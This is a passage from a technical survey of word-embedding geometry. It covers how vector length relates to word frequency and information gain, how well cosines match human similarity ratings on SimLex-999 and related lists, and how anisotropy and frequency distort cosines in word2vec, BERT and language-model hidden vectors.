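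*RAND-WALK* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2015) presents the best-known theory linking vector length to word frequency. It models text as the work of a writer whose topic drifts slowly. The topic at any moment is a vector $x$ of length 1, and the writer produces the word $t$ with probability proportional to $e^{w_t \cdot x}$, where $w_t$ is the word's vector.

If the word vectors point fairly evenly in all directions, that total is nearly the same for every topic. Call it $Z$. A word's overall frequency is then its average probability over all topics:

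$$p(t) \approx \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[e^{w_t \cdot x}\big].$$

For vectors with $d$ entries, the dot product $w_t \cdot x$ varies across topics roughly like a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $|w_t|^2/d$. The average of $e$ to the power of such a quantity is $e$ to the power of half its variance, so

$$\log p(t) \approx \frac{|w_t|^2}{2d} - \log Z.$$

More frequent words should therefore have longer vectors. With 300 entries, each doubling of frequency adds about 416 to the squared norm.

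Arora and colleagues tested this on 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, using words with at least 1,000 occurrences. The correlation between squared norm and the logarithm of frequency was 0.75, so frequency accounted for a little over half of the variation in squared norm. But these vectors came from a training method derived from the theory, which fits the logarithm of each pair's count to $|w_t + w_s|^2$ plus a constant. In that method, only a word's vector can reflect how common the word is. The correlation was much weaker for other types of vectors, including GloVe and word2vec, and Arora and colleagues suggest that extra freedom in fitting may be the reason. GloVe's formula, for example, is similar but gives every word an extra adjustable number, which can absorb its frequency.

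The theory also poorly fits words like "the", which are common whatever the topic. The dot product $w_t \cdot x$ averages to zero over all topics, so in the theory a word can be frequent only if it is extremely common under some topics and rare under others. If the dot product has a standard deviation of 1 for one word and 3 for another, the second word is about 55 times as frequent. The second word is also about 400 times as likely under a topic where its dot product is one standard deviation above average as under a topic where it is one standard deviation below. Arora and colleagues suspect that very frequent words don't fit their model, and they limit the influence of very frequent word pairs in training.

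In this theory, a long vector still goes with high information gain. The PMI of two words is approximately their dot product divided by $d$, so a longer vector makes a word's PMI values more extreme. But the theory implies that frequent words are the informative ones, unlike the account by Oyama and colleagues, who measured the reverse on text8.

Both accounts fit common words best, but they describe vectors from different training methods. Arora and colleagues' lower limit was 1,000 uses in 3 billion tokens, or about one in 3 million. Oyama and colleagues fitted their line to words with more than 1,000 uses in 17 million tokens, or about one in 17,000. The rise in length with frequency among the rarest SGNS words, described earlier, matches the direction Arora and colleagues predict, but it occurs outside the range where their formula works best, and incomplete training is a likelier cause.

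### Planting artificial words

In ordinary text, a word's frequency is tied to the contexts it appears in. *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings* (Wilson and Schakel, 2015), a follow-up to the physics study, separated the two by editing the corpus. It used 482 million words of Wikipedia and word2vec's other training method, continuous bag-of-words (CBOW), which predicts a word from the average of the surrounding words' vectors.

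To vary frequency alone, Wilson and Schakel replaced every occurrence of a chosen word with one of several artificial words. For example, about half of the occurrences of "cat" became CAT_1, a quarter CAT_2, an eighth CAT_3, and so on. All the copies therefore appeared in roughly the same kinds of context. They did this for "the" and eight randomly chosen words, including "lawsuit", "mercury" and "squad".

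The more frequent copies had longer vectors. This confirms that frequency affects length directly, as Schakel and Wilson had inferred from the names of the months. But when Wilson and Schakel plotted length against frequency, the lines for different words rarely crossed. If one word's copies had longer vectors than another's at one frequency, they usually did at other frequencies too, so something besides frequency also affected length.

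In a second experiment, Wilson and Schakel kept frequency fixed and varied the contexts. They made seven equally frequent copies of each of eight words and placed a share of each copy's occurrences at random in the corpus. That share rose in equal steps from zero for the first copy to 100 percent for the last. Vector length fell roughly linearly as the share increased. Since frequency was constant, the change in contexts must have caused the fall.

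This is the most direct evidence that length reflects more than how often a word occurs. It covers only a few words and one training setup, and that setup used CBOW, which isn't the method the information-gain derivation describes. Wilson and Schakel limit their interpretation to comparisons within a narrow frequency range, where they take length as a measure of how distinctive a word's contexts are.

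The first experiment also hints at why frequency affects length. The formula for perfectly trained SGNS vectors doesn't include the word's own frequency, so two words with the same co-occurrence distribution should have the same vector, however often each occurs. The same reasoning applies to the copies in CBOW, because CAT_1 and CAT_2 are equally good clues to a missing word nearby. Their difference in length therefore suggests that training was incomplete, especially for the rarer copies.

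Wilson and Schakel also inserted a meaningless word, VOID, at random places until it made up 0.5 percent of the text. VOID co-occurs with other words in proportion to their overall frequencies, so its information gain is zero. They were surprised that its vector had a length of about 2.5 instead of zero. This length hardly changed with VOID's frequency. The information-gain derivation may explain this, because length there is measured from $w_0$, the vector that reproduces the overall word distribution, which need not be zero. Wilson and Schakel asked whether moving VOID's vector to the origin would improve similarity scores. Later researchers did something similar when they subtracted the frequency-weighted average vector.

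Dividing vectors by their lengths doesn't remove the effect of frequency either. The direction of the vector changed steadily from the most frequent copy of "the" to the rarest. Tobias Schnabel and colleagues had found in 2015 that a simple classifier could tell very rare words from other words by the direction of their CBOW vectors.

### Why rare words look more informative than they are

Incomplete training makes the vectors of rare words too short, but the limited size of the corpus makes the information gain of these words look higher than it is.

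In a language with two equally common neighbours, a word that favours neither has a true information gain of zero. If the word has only one recorded neighbour, that neighbour seems to have a probability of 100 percent, and the measured gain is $\log 2 = 0.69$. With two recorded neighbours, there is an even chance that they are the same, so the measured gain averages 0.35. With four, it averages 0.15. The error shrinks as the word occurs more often, but it doesn't average out because the measured gain is never negative.

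The problem is much worse with a real vocabulary. Oyama and colleagues counted neighbours up to ten words away on each side, so a word used 10 times has about 200 recorded neighbours. Almost all of the 254,000 words in text8 are therefore never counted as its neighbours, whatever it means.

Oyama and colleagues estimated the error by shuffling the words of the corpus, which keeps each word's frequency the same but makes its neighbours random. In an infinitely large shuffled corpus, every word would have an information gain of zero, so any gain in a finite one is error. They averaged this error over ten shuffles and subtracted the average from the word's original information gain.

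The same method would work for norms, but they thought training new vectors on each shuffled corpus would take too much computation. Instead, they sorted words into narrow frequency bands of at least 50 words each, and subtracted the 3rd percentile of the squared norms in each band from the squared norm of every word in it. For example, if the 3rd percentile is 20 in one band and 5 in another, a word with a squared norm of 26 in the first band and a word with 11 in the second both get a corrected value of 6.

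This method treats the least informative words in every band as equally uninformative. Oyama and colleagues think that rarer words are more informative to some extent, and the subtraction can remove this real difference along with the error. A corrected norm therefore mostly shows how a word compares with others of similar frequency. The method's advantage over shuffling is that it also removes any shortening from incomplete training that affects a whole band equally.

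### Names and verbs

Oyama and colleagues tested whether the corrected norms could distinguish proper nouns from verbs and adjectives, since names tend to appear in a limited range of contexts. They used 10,561 proper nouns, 4,771 verbs and 2,695 adjectives from text8, each occurring at least 10 times. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen proper noun ranks above a randomly chosen verb or adjective, which is 0.5 by chance.

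| Measure | Names vs verbs, raw | Names vs verbs, corrected | Names vs adjectives, raw | Names vs adjectives, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared norm | 0.656 | 0.842 | 0.626 | 0.728 |
| Information gain | 0.651 | 0.826 | 0.613 | 0.699 |
| Entropy of neighbours | 0.582 | 0.715 | 0.581 | 0.645 |

Subtracting a baseline for each frequency raised the scores, so differences in frequency had been masking part of the signal. If the norm reflected only word frequency, the subtraction should have pushed the scores towards chance.

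The list of proper nouns came from an automatic tagger and a database of names, and it ignored capital letters, so it wrongly included "storm", "sale" and "discover". These three were in the tenth of the list with the lowest corrected information gain, while "Honda", "Interpol" and "Gabon" were in the highest tenth. The errors probably lowered the scores.

These tests used raw norms, whose values the training objective doesn't fully determine. Oyama and colleagues report a similar trend for the norm weighted by $G$, which doesn't have that problem.

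### Broader and narrower terms

A hypernym is a broader term, as "cat" is for "munchkin", a breed of cat. The narrower word should be more informative, so Oyama and colleagues predicted that the word with the shorter vector in each pair would be the hypernym. Choosing the more frequent word is also a strong method, because broader words are usually more common.

To remove this advantage, they split the pairs by whether the hypernym was the more or less frequent word, and gave both groups equal weight. Always choosing the more frequent word is then always right in one group and always wrong in the other, so it scores exactly 50 percent. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over four collections. The last column instead uses the results for the separate collections to count each of the 8,158 pairs once.

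| Measure | Hypernym more frequent | Hypernym less frequent | Average of both groups | All pairs counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 100 | 0 | 50 | 67.5 |
| Squared norm | 94.07 | 24.89 | 59.48 | 71.7 |
| Corrected squared norm | 75.86 | 61.81 | 68.84 | 70.4 |
| Information gain | 96.46 | 17.84 | 57.15 | 70.9 |
| Corrected information gain | 65.90 | 62.94 | 64.42 | 64.5 |

The corrected norm had the best average of all the measures tested, including several that other researchers had designed for this task. Its advantage over frequency comes from the pairs where frequency is misleading, which it gets right about 62 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the norm contains information that word counts don't.

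However, the gain from 59.48 to 68.84 percent depends on giving both groups equal weight. When every pair was counted once, the raw norm was slightly more accurate than the corrected one, and it beat plain frequency by only about 4 points. Frequency helps identify the broader word, and correcting for it removes that information. The correction makes sense for finding out what length adds to frequency, but not necessarily for guessing hypernyms.

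In the same results, raw norms follow frequency closely. The more frequent word had the shorter vector in about 87 percent of the pairs, and the lower value after the correction in about 63 percent. Some of the remaining link may be real, since broader words tend to be both more common and less informative, but the correction may also have missed part of the effect of frequency.

### What the keyword test measured

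The keyword test described earlier is weaker evidence about length. The ranking that did best in 10 of the 15 collections multiplied frequency by information gain and didn't use norms. Since frequency is part of that score, the result can't show what remains once frequency is removed.

Oyama and colleagues chose the product because doubling it gives a standard statistic for testing whether a word's neighbours differ from random ones. A word can score high because its neighbours are very distinctive, or because they are slightly distinctive and the word occurs often.

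The size of the benefit also varied greatly between collections. A document's score is 100 divided by the rank of its highest-ranked keyword. In one collection of 30 articles, the product averaged 36.88 and frequency alone averaged 15.92. In a collection of news stories, the product averaged 40.47 and frequency 25.73, but random order averaged 39.64. In a collection of 755 abstracts, the product averaged 10.08, well below frequency (18.27) and about the same as random order (10.14).

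### How quickly people recognise a word

Psychologists have tested whether vector length relates to human reading. Shen and Baayen (2026), in *Compound Interpretation Is Based on Analogy*, analysed response times for 8,752 two-character Chinese words. The times come from an earlier experiment in which native speakers decided as quickly as possible whether each string of characters was a real word.

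Shen and Baayen controlled for frequency. Their statistical models include the logarithm of each word's frequency in film subtitles and allow its effect to follow a curve. The models also include the number of other words that share the second character and measures of how well the meanings of the two characters predict the meaning of the whole word.

They compare models by AIC, a score that falls when a model fits better and rises with each added parameter. Adding the length of the word's vector lowered the AIC by 98 in one model and 102 in another. With this many words, these drops are strong evidence that length improves the prediction. Removing frequency from the same two models, before length was added, raised it by 4,264 and 4,495.

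AIC differences grow with the number of words, so they don't directly measure the size of an effect. If the models' errors are normally distributed, a difference of 100 across 8,752 words means that length reduces the unexplained variation in response times by about 1 percent. Frequency reduces it by about 40 percent.

Even this small contribution may not be independent of frequency. Shen and Baayen used ready-made vectors from the technology company Tencent but took their frequency counts from film subtitles. A word that is rare in subtitles may be common in the text used to train the vectors. Its vector could then be long because of its frequency in the training text, which the models don't include. A stricter test would also control for that frequency.

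Shen and Baayen suggest that length may measure how much evidence there is that a string is a word. On this view, a vector close to zero belongs to a word the model hasn't learned well, which is hard to tell from a non-word. They point out that length rises with frequency in their vectors, which fits this explanation. Length would then measure exposure to a word, and would be more like the effect of incomplete training than like information gain. They also caution that the comparison between their models could change with other vectors, frequency counts or control variables.

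The recognition times therefore add little support for the information-gain account. The best evidence for it is still the planted words and the tests with corrected norms, all from word2vec-type vectors. They show that length carries a moderate signal beyond frequency, which separates names from verbs fairly well but is much weaker at telling broader words from narrower ones. The signal is only usable when comparing words of similar frequency from the same training run, because length on its own could reflect distinctive contexts, a low word count or too little training.

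## Whether angles match the similarity that people judge

To test whether cosines capture meaning, researchers usually compare them with people's ratings. Raters score pairs of words for similarity, researchers average the scores for each pair, and Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the order of the ratings agrees with the order of the cosines. For $n$ pairs without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)},$$

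where $d_i$ is the difference between a pair's rank by rating and its rank by cosine. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they have nothing to do with each other. Here is an example with real ratings from *SimLex-999* (Hill, Reichart and Korhonen, 2014) and invented cosines:

| Pair | Rating out of 10 | Rank by rating | Cosine | Rank by cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| student, pupil | 9.40 | 1 | 0.6 | 2 |
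| win, dominate | 5.68 | 2 | 0.4 | 3 |
| smart, dumb | 0.60 | 3 | 0.7 | 1 |
| dirty, narrow | 0.30 | 4 | 0.1 | 4 |

The squared differences are 1, 1, 4 and 0, so the correlation is $1 - 36/60 = 0.4$. Only the high cosine of "smart" and "dumb" lowers the correlation, since the other three pairs are in the right order.

This test uses only the order of the values. If all four cosines lay between 0.90 and 0.95 in the same order, the correlation would still be 0.4. A high correlation therefore can't show that a particular cosine, such as 0.7, means two words are similar.

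### Similar or merely related

Coffee and cups are related because they go together, but they are not very similar. WordSim-353, a widely used list of word pairs from 2001, doesn't separate relatedness from similarity. Raters scored similarity from 0 to 10, but the instructions described 10 as "VERY closely related" and counted antonyms as similar. Each pair's score is the average of ratings from 13 to 16 people, according to *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025). "Coffee" and "cup" averaged 6.8, higher than "car" and "train".

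Hill and colleagues designed SimLex-999 to measure similarity alone. They recruited 500 native English speakers, explained similarity using synonyms such as "cup" and "mug", and warned that "car" and "tyre" are related but not similar. About 50 people rated each pair. Of the 999 pairs, 900 came from an experiment in which people wrote down the first related word that came to mind, so the list contains many associated words with very different meanings. "Vanish" and "disappear" scored 9.80, and "shrink" and "grow" scored 0.23.

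To check that the instructions caused the difference, the researchers asked 100 more people to rate the WordSim-353 pairs under the SimLex-999 rules. The average rating fell from 5.91 to 4.07. The new ratings correlated with the old ones at 0.73 for pairs that earlier researchers had classed as similar, but at 0.38 for pairs that were related but not similar. A model's score therefore depends partly on the instructions the raters were given.

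Antonyms show why similarity is the harder test for word vectors. "Hot" and "cold" are opposites, but both describe weather, water, meals and hands. Suppose they have these PMI values with four neighbours (the numbers are invented):

| | weather | water | sauce | war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| cold | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

The cosine between the rows for "hot" and "cold" is 0.85. The two words differ on "sauce" and "war", but only because of the phrases "hot sauce" and "cold war", and nothing in the table marks "hot" and "cold" as opposites. A method that learns from shared neighbours gives antonyms similar vectors because antonyms have similar neighbours.

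Hill and colleagues found that the learned vectors they tested scored worse on the 333 most strongly associated pairs than on the whole list. Training on grammatical relations instead of plain runs of text helped. The models they compared by word class matched people's ratings best for adjectives, although one would expect antonyms to cause the most trouble there. Raters also agreed with each other most about adjectives, perhaps because the words in many of those pairs lie on a single scale, such as from freezing to hot.

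### How close the match is

Hill et al. (2014) measured a correlation of 0.414 on SimLex-999 for word2vec vectors trained on running text. *One Word Is Not Enough* (Ranjan, 2025) compares published scores for static vectors (one fixed vector per word) with those for newer models that turn any text into a vector. MEN is a list of 3,000 word pairs that people judged for relatedness.

| Vectors | SimLex-999 | WordSim-353 | MEN |
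|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec (2013) | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| GloVe (2014) | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| fastText (2017) | 0.42 | not given | 0.81 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large (2024), word alone | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| The same, with the best prompt | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Cohere embed-english-v3.0 (2024), word alone | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| The same, with the best prompt | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

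The prompts are short phrases placed before the word, such as "Represent the semantic concept:". Ranjan thinks they help because these models probably learned mostly from sentences, so a word on its own is unusual input. For one model, voyage-3, a prompt raised the correlation on SimLex-999 from -0.07 to 0.59. The best scores are slightly too high because he chose each model's best prompt using the same word pairs he used for scoring.

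*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports a slightly higher SimLex-999 score, 0.705, for cosines between vectors from a language model prompted with 48 demonstrations. Comparing the same vectors by the rank order of their entries, instead of by cosine, raised the score to 0.771. On MTurk-771, a list of relatedness ratings, the cosines scored 0.668, below the 0.753 of fastText, a much older and simpler method. The recent progress is therefore mostly in similarity, since static vectors were already good at relatedness.

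A rank correlation is easier to understand as how often the cosines and the average ratings rank two randomly chosen word pairs in the same order of similarity. If ratings and cosines are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.44 means that the orders match about 65 percent of the time, and a correlation of 0.7 means about 75 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Human raters also disagree with each other. On SimLex-999, the average correlation between two raters was 0.67. The best cosines score higher, but this doesn't show that they do better than people, because they are scored against an average over dozens of raters, which is much less noisy than one person's answers. On WordSim-353, the correlation between two raters was 0.61, and it rose to 0.76 when one rater was compared with the average of the others.

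Physical quantities avoid the problem of human disagreement, because 3 metres is objectively closer to 2.5 metres than 7.5 metres is. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested 24 models on phrases like these. On average, the cosines correctly identified which of two quantities was closer to a third 68 percent of the time, and the best model reached 75 percent. Larger models were not clearly better. In both models that the paper examines most closely, "2.5 meters" was nearer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters".

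Opitz and Michail found that the cosines depended strongly on how similar the phrases were as strings of characters. They also trained a formula that could weight the vectors' entries differently, but it improved the match only a little. They tested short phrases rather than single words, but their results show that models with good scores on word lists can still fail at simple comparisons.

### Why unrelated words can have high cosines

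If vectors were spread evenly in all directions, unrelated words would have cosines near 0. In many models they don't, because the vectors crowd into a few directions, which researchers call anisotropy. Mimno and Thompson (2017), in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, found that SGNS word vectors all point in roughly the same direction and that the context vectors point the opposite way. GloVe vectors did not have this shape.

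The random words in SGNS training cause this. At the start, every pair gets a probability of about 0.5, so each real pair pulls a word vector toward a context vector with weight 0.5, and each random pair pushes it away from one with the same weight. With five random words per real pair, the pushes outweigh the pulls five to one, and the two sets of vectors drift apart.

As the dot products become negative, the pushes weaken and the pulls strengthen until they balance. For the word "tuesday", the average pull settled at 0.693 and the average push at 0.138, almost exactly a fifth of the pull. When Mimno and Thompson raised the number of random words from 1 to 15, the word vectors lined up more strongly with their average. This fits the formula for perfect training, in which the dot product of a word and a context is their PMI minus $\log k$, where $k$ is the number of random words. With $k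 = 5$, a pair that occurs together as often as expected by chance should have a dot product of -1.61.

To see what a shared direction does to cosines, suppose that every word vector is the sum of a part $m$, the same for all words, and a part $u$ of its own, at right angles to $m$. If all the $u$ have the same length $r$, then

$$\cos(w, w') = \frac{|m|^2 + r^2 \cos(u, u')}{|m|^2 + r^2}.$$

When the part that words share is as long as each word's own part, a cosine of 0 between two words' own parts becomes an overall cosine of 0.5, and a cosine of 0.4 becomes 0.7.

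Subtracting the average vector removes $m$ and brings the values back to 0 and 0.4. But in this simple case it doesn't change the order of any two pairs, so a rank correlation stays the same. When Mimno and Thompson trained 50-entry vectors on the small corpus text8, subtracting the average changed the correlation only slightly, from 0.283 to 0.271 on SimLex-999 and from 0.556 to 0.575 on MEN. Anisotropy can therefore make the size of a cosine misleading while barely affecting scores on the standard lists.

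Kawin Ethayarajh showed in 2019 that the vectors language models compute for words in context also crowd into a narrow cone. The average cosine between the input embeddings of such models varies a great deal from model to model. Luisto (2025), in *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors*, calculated the cosine between every pair of tokens in 13 older models. The average was 0.02 for the smaller version of RoBERTa, 0.27 for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.53 for DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT.

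Jiaqi Mu, Suma Bhat and Pramod Viswanath proposed a stronger repair in 2018, which removes the few directions along which the vectors vary most, as well as the average. If $\mu$ is the average vector and $p_1, \dots, p_D$ are these directions, each with length 1, the repaired vector is

$$w' = w - \mu - \sum_{i=1}^{D} \big[p_i \cdot (w - \mu)\big]\, p_i.$$

Such a repair assumes that the dominant directions carry little meaning. That may be true if they mostly separate frequent words from rare ones. But Karkada and colleagues found recognisable topics, such as government and location, in the largest patterns in word2vec vectors, and deleting those would remove some of the words' meaning. The choice of average also matters. Yokoi and colleagues got better sentence scores by subtracting a frequency-weighted average, but not by subtracting the ordinary one.

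### Frequent words seem less similar than they are

Anisotropy raises the cosines between all words, but frequency shifts some cosines relative to others, which can change how word pairs rank by similarity. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues studied this effect of frequency in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022). They used BERT, which gives each occurrence of a word its own vector, and 5,423 sentence pairs from the WiC dataset. Both sentences in a pair contain the same word, and a label records whether it has the same meaning in both. For example, "carry" means different things when someone carries camping gear and when sound carries over water.

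They separated the same-meaning pairs from the different-meaning pairs, so that differences in meaning couldn't explain the result, and fitted a regression to each group:

$$\cos = a + b_1 \log_2(\text{frequency}) + b_2 \log_2(\text{senses}) + b_3\,\text{noun} + b_4\,\text{same form} + \text{error}.$$

Here "senses" is the number of dictionary senses, "noun" is 1 for nouns and 0 for verbs, and "same form" is 1 if the word has the same ending in both sentences. More frequent words had lower cosines in both groups. On its own, frequency accounted for 13 percent of the variation in the same-meaning group and 14 percent in the other.

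Zhou and colleagues also counted a pair as having the same meaning if its cosine was above 0.8. They chose this threshold because it gave the best accuracy on the training pairs. Among the tenth of the pairs with the most frequent words, people judged that 54 percent had the same meaning, but 25 percent had a cosine above 0.8.

A second collection, SCWS, includes pairs of different words and has human ratings from 1 to 10. Frequent words still had lower cosines after the researchers controlled for these ratings. But when they predicted the ratings from the cosines, adding frequency raised the share of variation explained only from 44.3 to 44.6 percent, so a simple linear correction for frequency hardly helps.

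The distortion probably occurs because BERT spreads the vectors of a frequent word over a larger region. The researchers took ten occurrences of each of 39,621 words and found the smallest ball containing each word's ten vectors. The correlation between the ball's radius and the logarithm of the word's frequency was 0.62. A larger ball covers a wider range of angles. In two dimensions, if the centre of the ball is 10 units from the origin, a radius of 3 covers 17 degrees on either side of the centre, and a radius of 5 covers 30 degrees. With a fixed similarity threshold, more of a frequent word's occurrences therefore fall outside it.

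Zhou and colleagues give a formal argument only for two dimensions, and they say it doesn't explain why a frequent word seems less similar to itself. Some of the spread may also reflect real differences in use, because a frequent word can have many shades of meaning that a count of dictionary senses misses.

Wannasuphoprasit, Zhou and Bollegala (2023), in *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting*, blame the lengths of the vectors. They averaged the BERT vectors of each word's occurrences and found that the length of the average tends to rise with frequency (a correlation of 0.38 for words other than stop words). The cosine divides by both lengths, so they reduce the length of each frequent word's vector before dividing:

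$$\cos_\alpha(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{|x|\,\alpha_x\,|y|\,\alpha_y}, \qquad \alpha = 1 + m(b - \log f),$$

where $f$ is the word's frequency. They fitted $m$ and $b$ to the human labels, separately for stop words and other words. With their values for other words ($m = 0.00427$ and $b = 4.821$), a word with $\log f = 14$ has an $\alpha$ of 0.96. If a pair of its occurrences has a cosine of 0.52, the correction raises it to 0.56. That takes it past their fitted threshold of 0.545, so the pair now counts as having the same meaning.

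The correction cut the slope of cosine against frequency by 52 percent for same-meaning pairs and by 57 percent for different-meaning pairs. On sentence pairs not used for fitting, it identified 84 percent of the same-meaning pairs, up from 75 percent, but the share of its "same meaning" answers that were right fell from 64 to 61 percent. Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues tested only BERT on WiC.

Their explanation is less convincing than the correction. Lengthening a vector without changing its direction scales its dot products by the same factor, so its cosines stay the same. A longer vector can have a lower cosine only if its direction has also changed. The formula works by raising the similarity scores of frequent words, whatever causes their low cosines.

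### Neighbours that depend on the sample

People often interpret a word's direction by listing its nearest neighbours, the words with the highest cosines to it. Maria Antoniak and David Mimno pointed out in 2018 that these lists can change when the training text changes slightly. The lists are least reliable for rare words. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Hellrich and Hahn, which found the neighbours of rare words unreliable, and a 2018 study by Wendlandt and colleagues, which linked a word's frequency to how much its neighbour lists overlap across different sets of vectors.

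Suppose a corpus has 10,000 documents, and only one of them uses a rare word in a way that makes the word's vector similar to that of "harbour". We can imitate a fresh corpus by drawing 10,000 documents at random from the original, allowing repeats. The chance that the sample omits that one document is $(1 - 1/10{,}000)^{10{,}000}$, or about 37 percent, and without it "harbour" could disappear from the list of words most similar to the rare word. The vector of a word that occurs in hundreds of documents depends much less on any one of them.

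Small changes to the training text can reorder a word's list of nearest neighbours when several of them have almost the same cosine. Training on several samples of the documents shows which neighbours recur and how much each cosine varies. Repeating the training on the same text with new random starting values doesn't show how much the results depend on the choice of documents, because every run uses the same ones.

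### Two warnings from whole texts

Researchers also use cosines to compare sentences and documents. Two recent studies of this practice show how cosines can mislead, though they are not direct evidence about word vectors.

Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments to its first 10 words, then to its first 20, and so on up to 150. With vectors from DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, the average cosine between comments rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. With BGE, a model trained to compare sentences, it rose from 0.452 to 0.612, but with mpnet, another such model, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151.

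A shared direction could produce this effect. A comment's DeBERTa vector is the average of its token vectors. If each token vector has a shared part and an independent part of equal length, averaging $n$ of them keeps the shared part but shrinks the squared length of the independent part to $1/n$ of its original value. The expected cosine between two unrelated texts of $n$ tokens each is then about $1/(1 + 1/n)$, which is 0.91 for 10 tokens and 0.99 for 150. Tokens in a real sentence are not independent, so this calculation only illustrates the mechanism, but Liu and Shu did find that longer comments lie closer to the average direction.

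An earlier study by Liu concluded from such cosines that conservatives on one Reddit forum began to write more alike after late 2022, while liberals on another forum changed much less. The reported rise in cosine was 0.0081, about an eighth of the effect of cutting comments to different lengths. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, 81 percent of the difference between the two groups remained. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared only comments of similar length.

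Subtracting the average vector changed how the average DeBERTa cosine depended on the number of words, but didn't remove the dependence. The average became 0.337 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150.

Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, compared different vectors for the same sentence, including the average of its token vectors and the vector of a special token that stands for the whole sentence. In the models Electra and DeBERTa, these two vectors were almost at right angles, but simple classifiers trained on either one did about equally well on many language tasks. In RoBERTa, the two vectors had a very high cosine, but the classifiers trained on them performed very differently. A classifier can give some entries of a vector more weight than others, while a cosine treats them all alike. The study compares vectors for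 the same sentence, so it doesn't show that cosines between different sentences are useless.

### What a cosine of 0.7 means

A cosine of 0.7 means that two vectors are about 46 degrees apart, not that the words are 70 percent similar or twice as similar as words with a cosine of 0.35. The same cosine can be high for one model and low for another. For random pairs of Reddit comments, Liu and Shu found average cosines of 0.924 with DeBERTa, 0.520 with BGE and 0.111 with mpnet, so 0.7 is unusually low for DeBERTa and very high for mpnet.

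How unusual a cosine is depends on the spread of the cosines as well as their average. In Luisto's figures for DistilBERT's input embeddings, the cosines have a standard deviation of 0.10, so 0.7 is only 1.7 standard deviations above the average. If they follow a normal distribution, as he finds they roughly do, about one random pair of tokens in 20 has a cosine above 0.7. In the smaller RoBERTa, 0.7 is more than 12 standard deviations above the average.

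To interpret a cosine of 0.7, we therefore need to compare it with the cosines of random pairs from the same model. The random pairs should be words about as frequent as the original two or, if we are comparing whole texts, texts about as long. If 0.7 is higher than nearly all of these cosines, and remains so when the model is trained on other samples of text, the two words probably occur in unusually similar contexts. They could be synonyms like "student" and "pupil" or opposites like "hot" and "cold", and we can't tell which from the cosine alone.

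## Whether the findings hold for the token vectors of language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from word2vec, GloVe and similar programs, which store nothing about a word except its vector. In a language model, a token's input vector is only the start of a long computation. The vector for "bank" is the same in "river bank" and "bank loan", and later layers determine which meaning applies. The input vector therefore doesn't need to hold as much of the word's meaning.

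Many tokens also aren't words. Most language models split text by byte-pair encoding, which joins neighbouring pieces into longer ones using fixed rules learned from a sample of text. The vocabulary usually keeps the intermediate pieces, so it can contain a fragment like "ocode", probably from "pseudocode". If the same few letters nearly always come just before a fragment, its co-occurrence distribution is narrow and its information gain is high, even though it means little by itself.

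Finally, many language models have separate input and output tables, and a finding about one table may not hold for the other.

### Information gain in hidden vectors

The information-gain derivation extends to any model that ends in a softmax, but there it describes hidden vectors, not token vectors. If each token $k$ has an added constant $b_k$, the softmax can be written as

$$p(k \mid h) = q(k)\,e^{v_k \cdot h - \psi(h)}, \qquad q(k) = \frac{e^{b_k}}{\sum_x e^{b_x}}.$$

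This has the same form as the SGNS formula. The hidden vector $h$ takes the place of the word vector, and the output vectors $v_k$ take the place of the context vectors. The same steps then give

$$2\,\mathrm{KL}(h) \approx (h - \bar{h})^\top G\,(h - \bar{h}),$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average hidden vector and $G$ is the covariance of the output vectors.

$\mathrm{KL}(h)$ measures how much the model's prediction at one position in a text differs from the overall frequencies of tokens. After "the United States of", a model gives almost all the probability to one word, so the gain is large. After "they bought a", the probability is spread over many words and the gain is smaller. The formula therefore measures how informative a context is, and doesn't predict the length of any token's row in either table.

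Oyama and colleagues tested the extension on 2,000 sentences with four models, the newest being Llama 2 (2023). They took the hidden vector with the lowest information gain as the reference point $h_0$. The table shows how much of the variation in information gain a straight-line fit on the squared distance from $h_0$ accounts for (R-squared), before and after rescaling by $G$.

| Model | Plain | Rescaled by $G$ |
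|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.183 | 0.003 |
| RoBERTa | 0.557 | 0.196 |
| GPT-2 | 0.054 | 0.431 |
| Llama 2 | 0.112 | 0.127 |

The corresponding figure for SGNS, with raw norms, was 0.831. The theory is about the rescaled distance, but rescaling improved the fit substantially only for GPT-2. It made the fit worse for BERT and RoBERTa, and for BERT it removed the relationship almost entirely.

Oyama and colleagues still conclude that an approximate linear relationship seems to hold overall. They also report cosines between 0.81 and 0.98 for the list of information gains and the list of squared lengths. This is weak evidence, because two lists of positive numbers usually have a high cosine. For example, the lists (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 2) have a correlation of zero but a cosine of 0.89.

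The fit is probably poor partly because the derivation assumes small information gains. If a context makes the next token certain, and that token makes up a thousandth of all text, the gain is $\log 1000 = 6.9$. In the earlier example with two neighbours, the approximation was already poor at a gain of 0.37. The normalisation layers of these models also standardise the size of hidden vectors, which limits how much information their lengths can carry.

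### Input norms and output norms

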